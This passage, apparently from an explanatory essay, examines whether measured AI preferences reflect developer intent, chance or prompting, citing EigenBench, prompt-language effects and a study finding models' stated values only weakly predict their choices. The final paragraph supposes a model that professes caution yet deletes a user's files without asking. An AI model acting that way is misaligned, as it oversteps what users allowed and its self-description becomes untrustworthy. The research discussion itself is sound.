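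This resembles the contrast between fitness and cell size, with the specification playing the role of maltose. Versions from one developer share a specification, so disagreement between them is better evidence of chance or history than disagreement between models from different developers, who may have wanted different things. However, the judges agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the apparent failures may be differences in interpretation.

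To measure the effect of chance properly, a developer would have to train the same model several times, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. The spread among these models would correspond to the spread among populations with one founder. If five separately trained copies of Claude differed as much as Claude differs from GPT, chance could explain the gap without any appeal to Anthropic's intentions. Researchers do this with small models, but each repetition would be very expensive for the largest ones, and no developer is known to have published such a comparison.

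### How much do measured preferences reveal?

A model's answers depend heavily on the instructions it is given. *EigenBench* (2025) combined one model from each of five developers with five instructions about character: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The models judged one another's answers, and the method turned these judgements into a score for each combination. The instructions accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the models for 21%.

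A model's own disposition affects the result, but a customer who writes the instructions can change it more than the choice of developer does. The test included only one model from each developer, so the 21% cannot be attributed to developers rather than to individual models. The 79% would have been lower with milder instructions, so it is not a fixed property of AI.

Smaller changes to the prompt can also affect a model's answers. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, switching the prompt's language was the most effective method tested for shifting a model's political position. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares a model's preferences among fifteen countries when writing a vlog script with its preferences when writing a school essay, and argues that context changes such preferences. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for an unusual metaphor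 reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. If two developers' models differ in a test, part of the reason may be that the prompt happened to suit one model's habits.

Even so, the measurements have some meaning. People also behave differently at work and at home, and we still say that they have values. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, the largest models' forced choices partly predicted their answers to questions that they could answer freely, such as which painting to save from a fire. The models chose their highest-rated option in more than 60% of these questions.

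Models' descriptions of their own values predict their decisions less well. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values that models endorsed in a questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values they chose in dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. The questionnaire therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the models' choices. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so a good answer carried no risk for the model.

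The relevant test of the habit that A's and B's models have in the running example would be to give each developer's model access to real files and see whether it asks before deleting them. Two models could both rate caution as very important in a questionnaire, and one could still delete the files without asking. Customers would notice that difference, so competition between developers could act more on such behaviour than on stated values.
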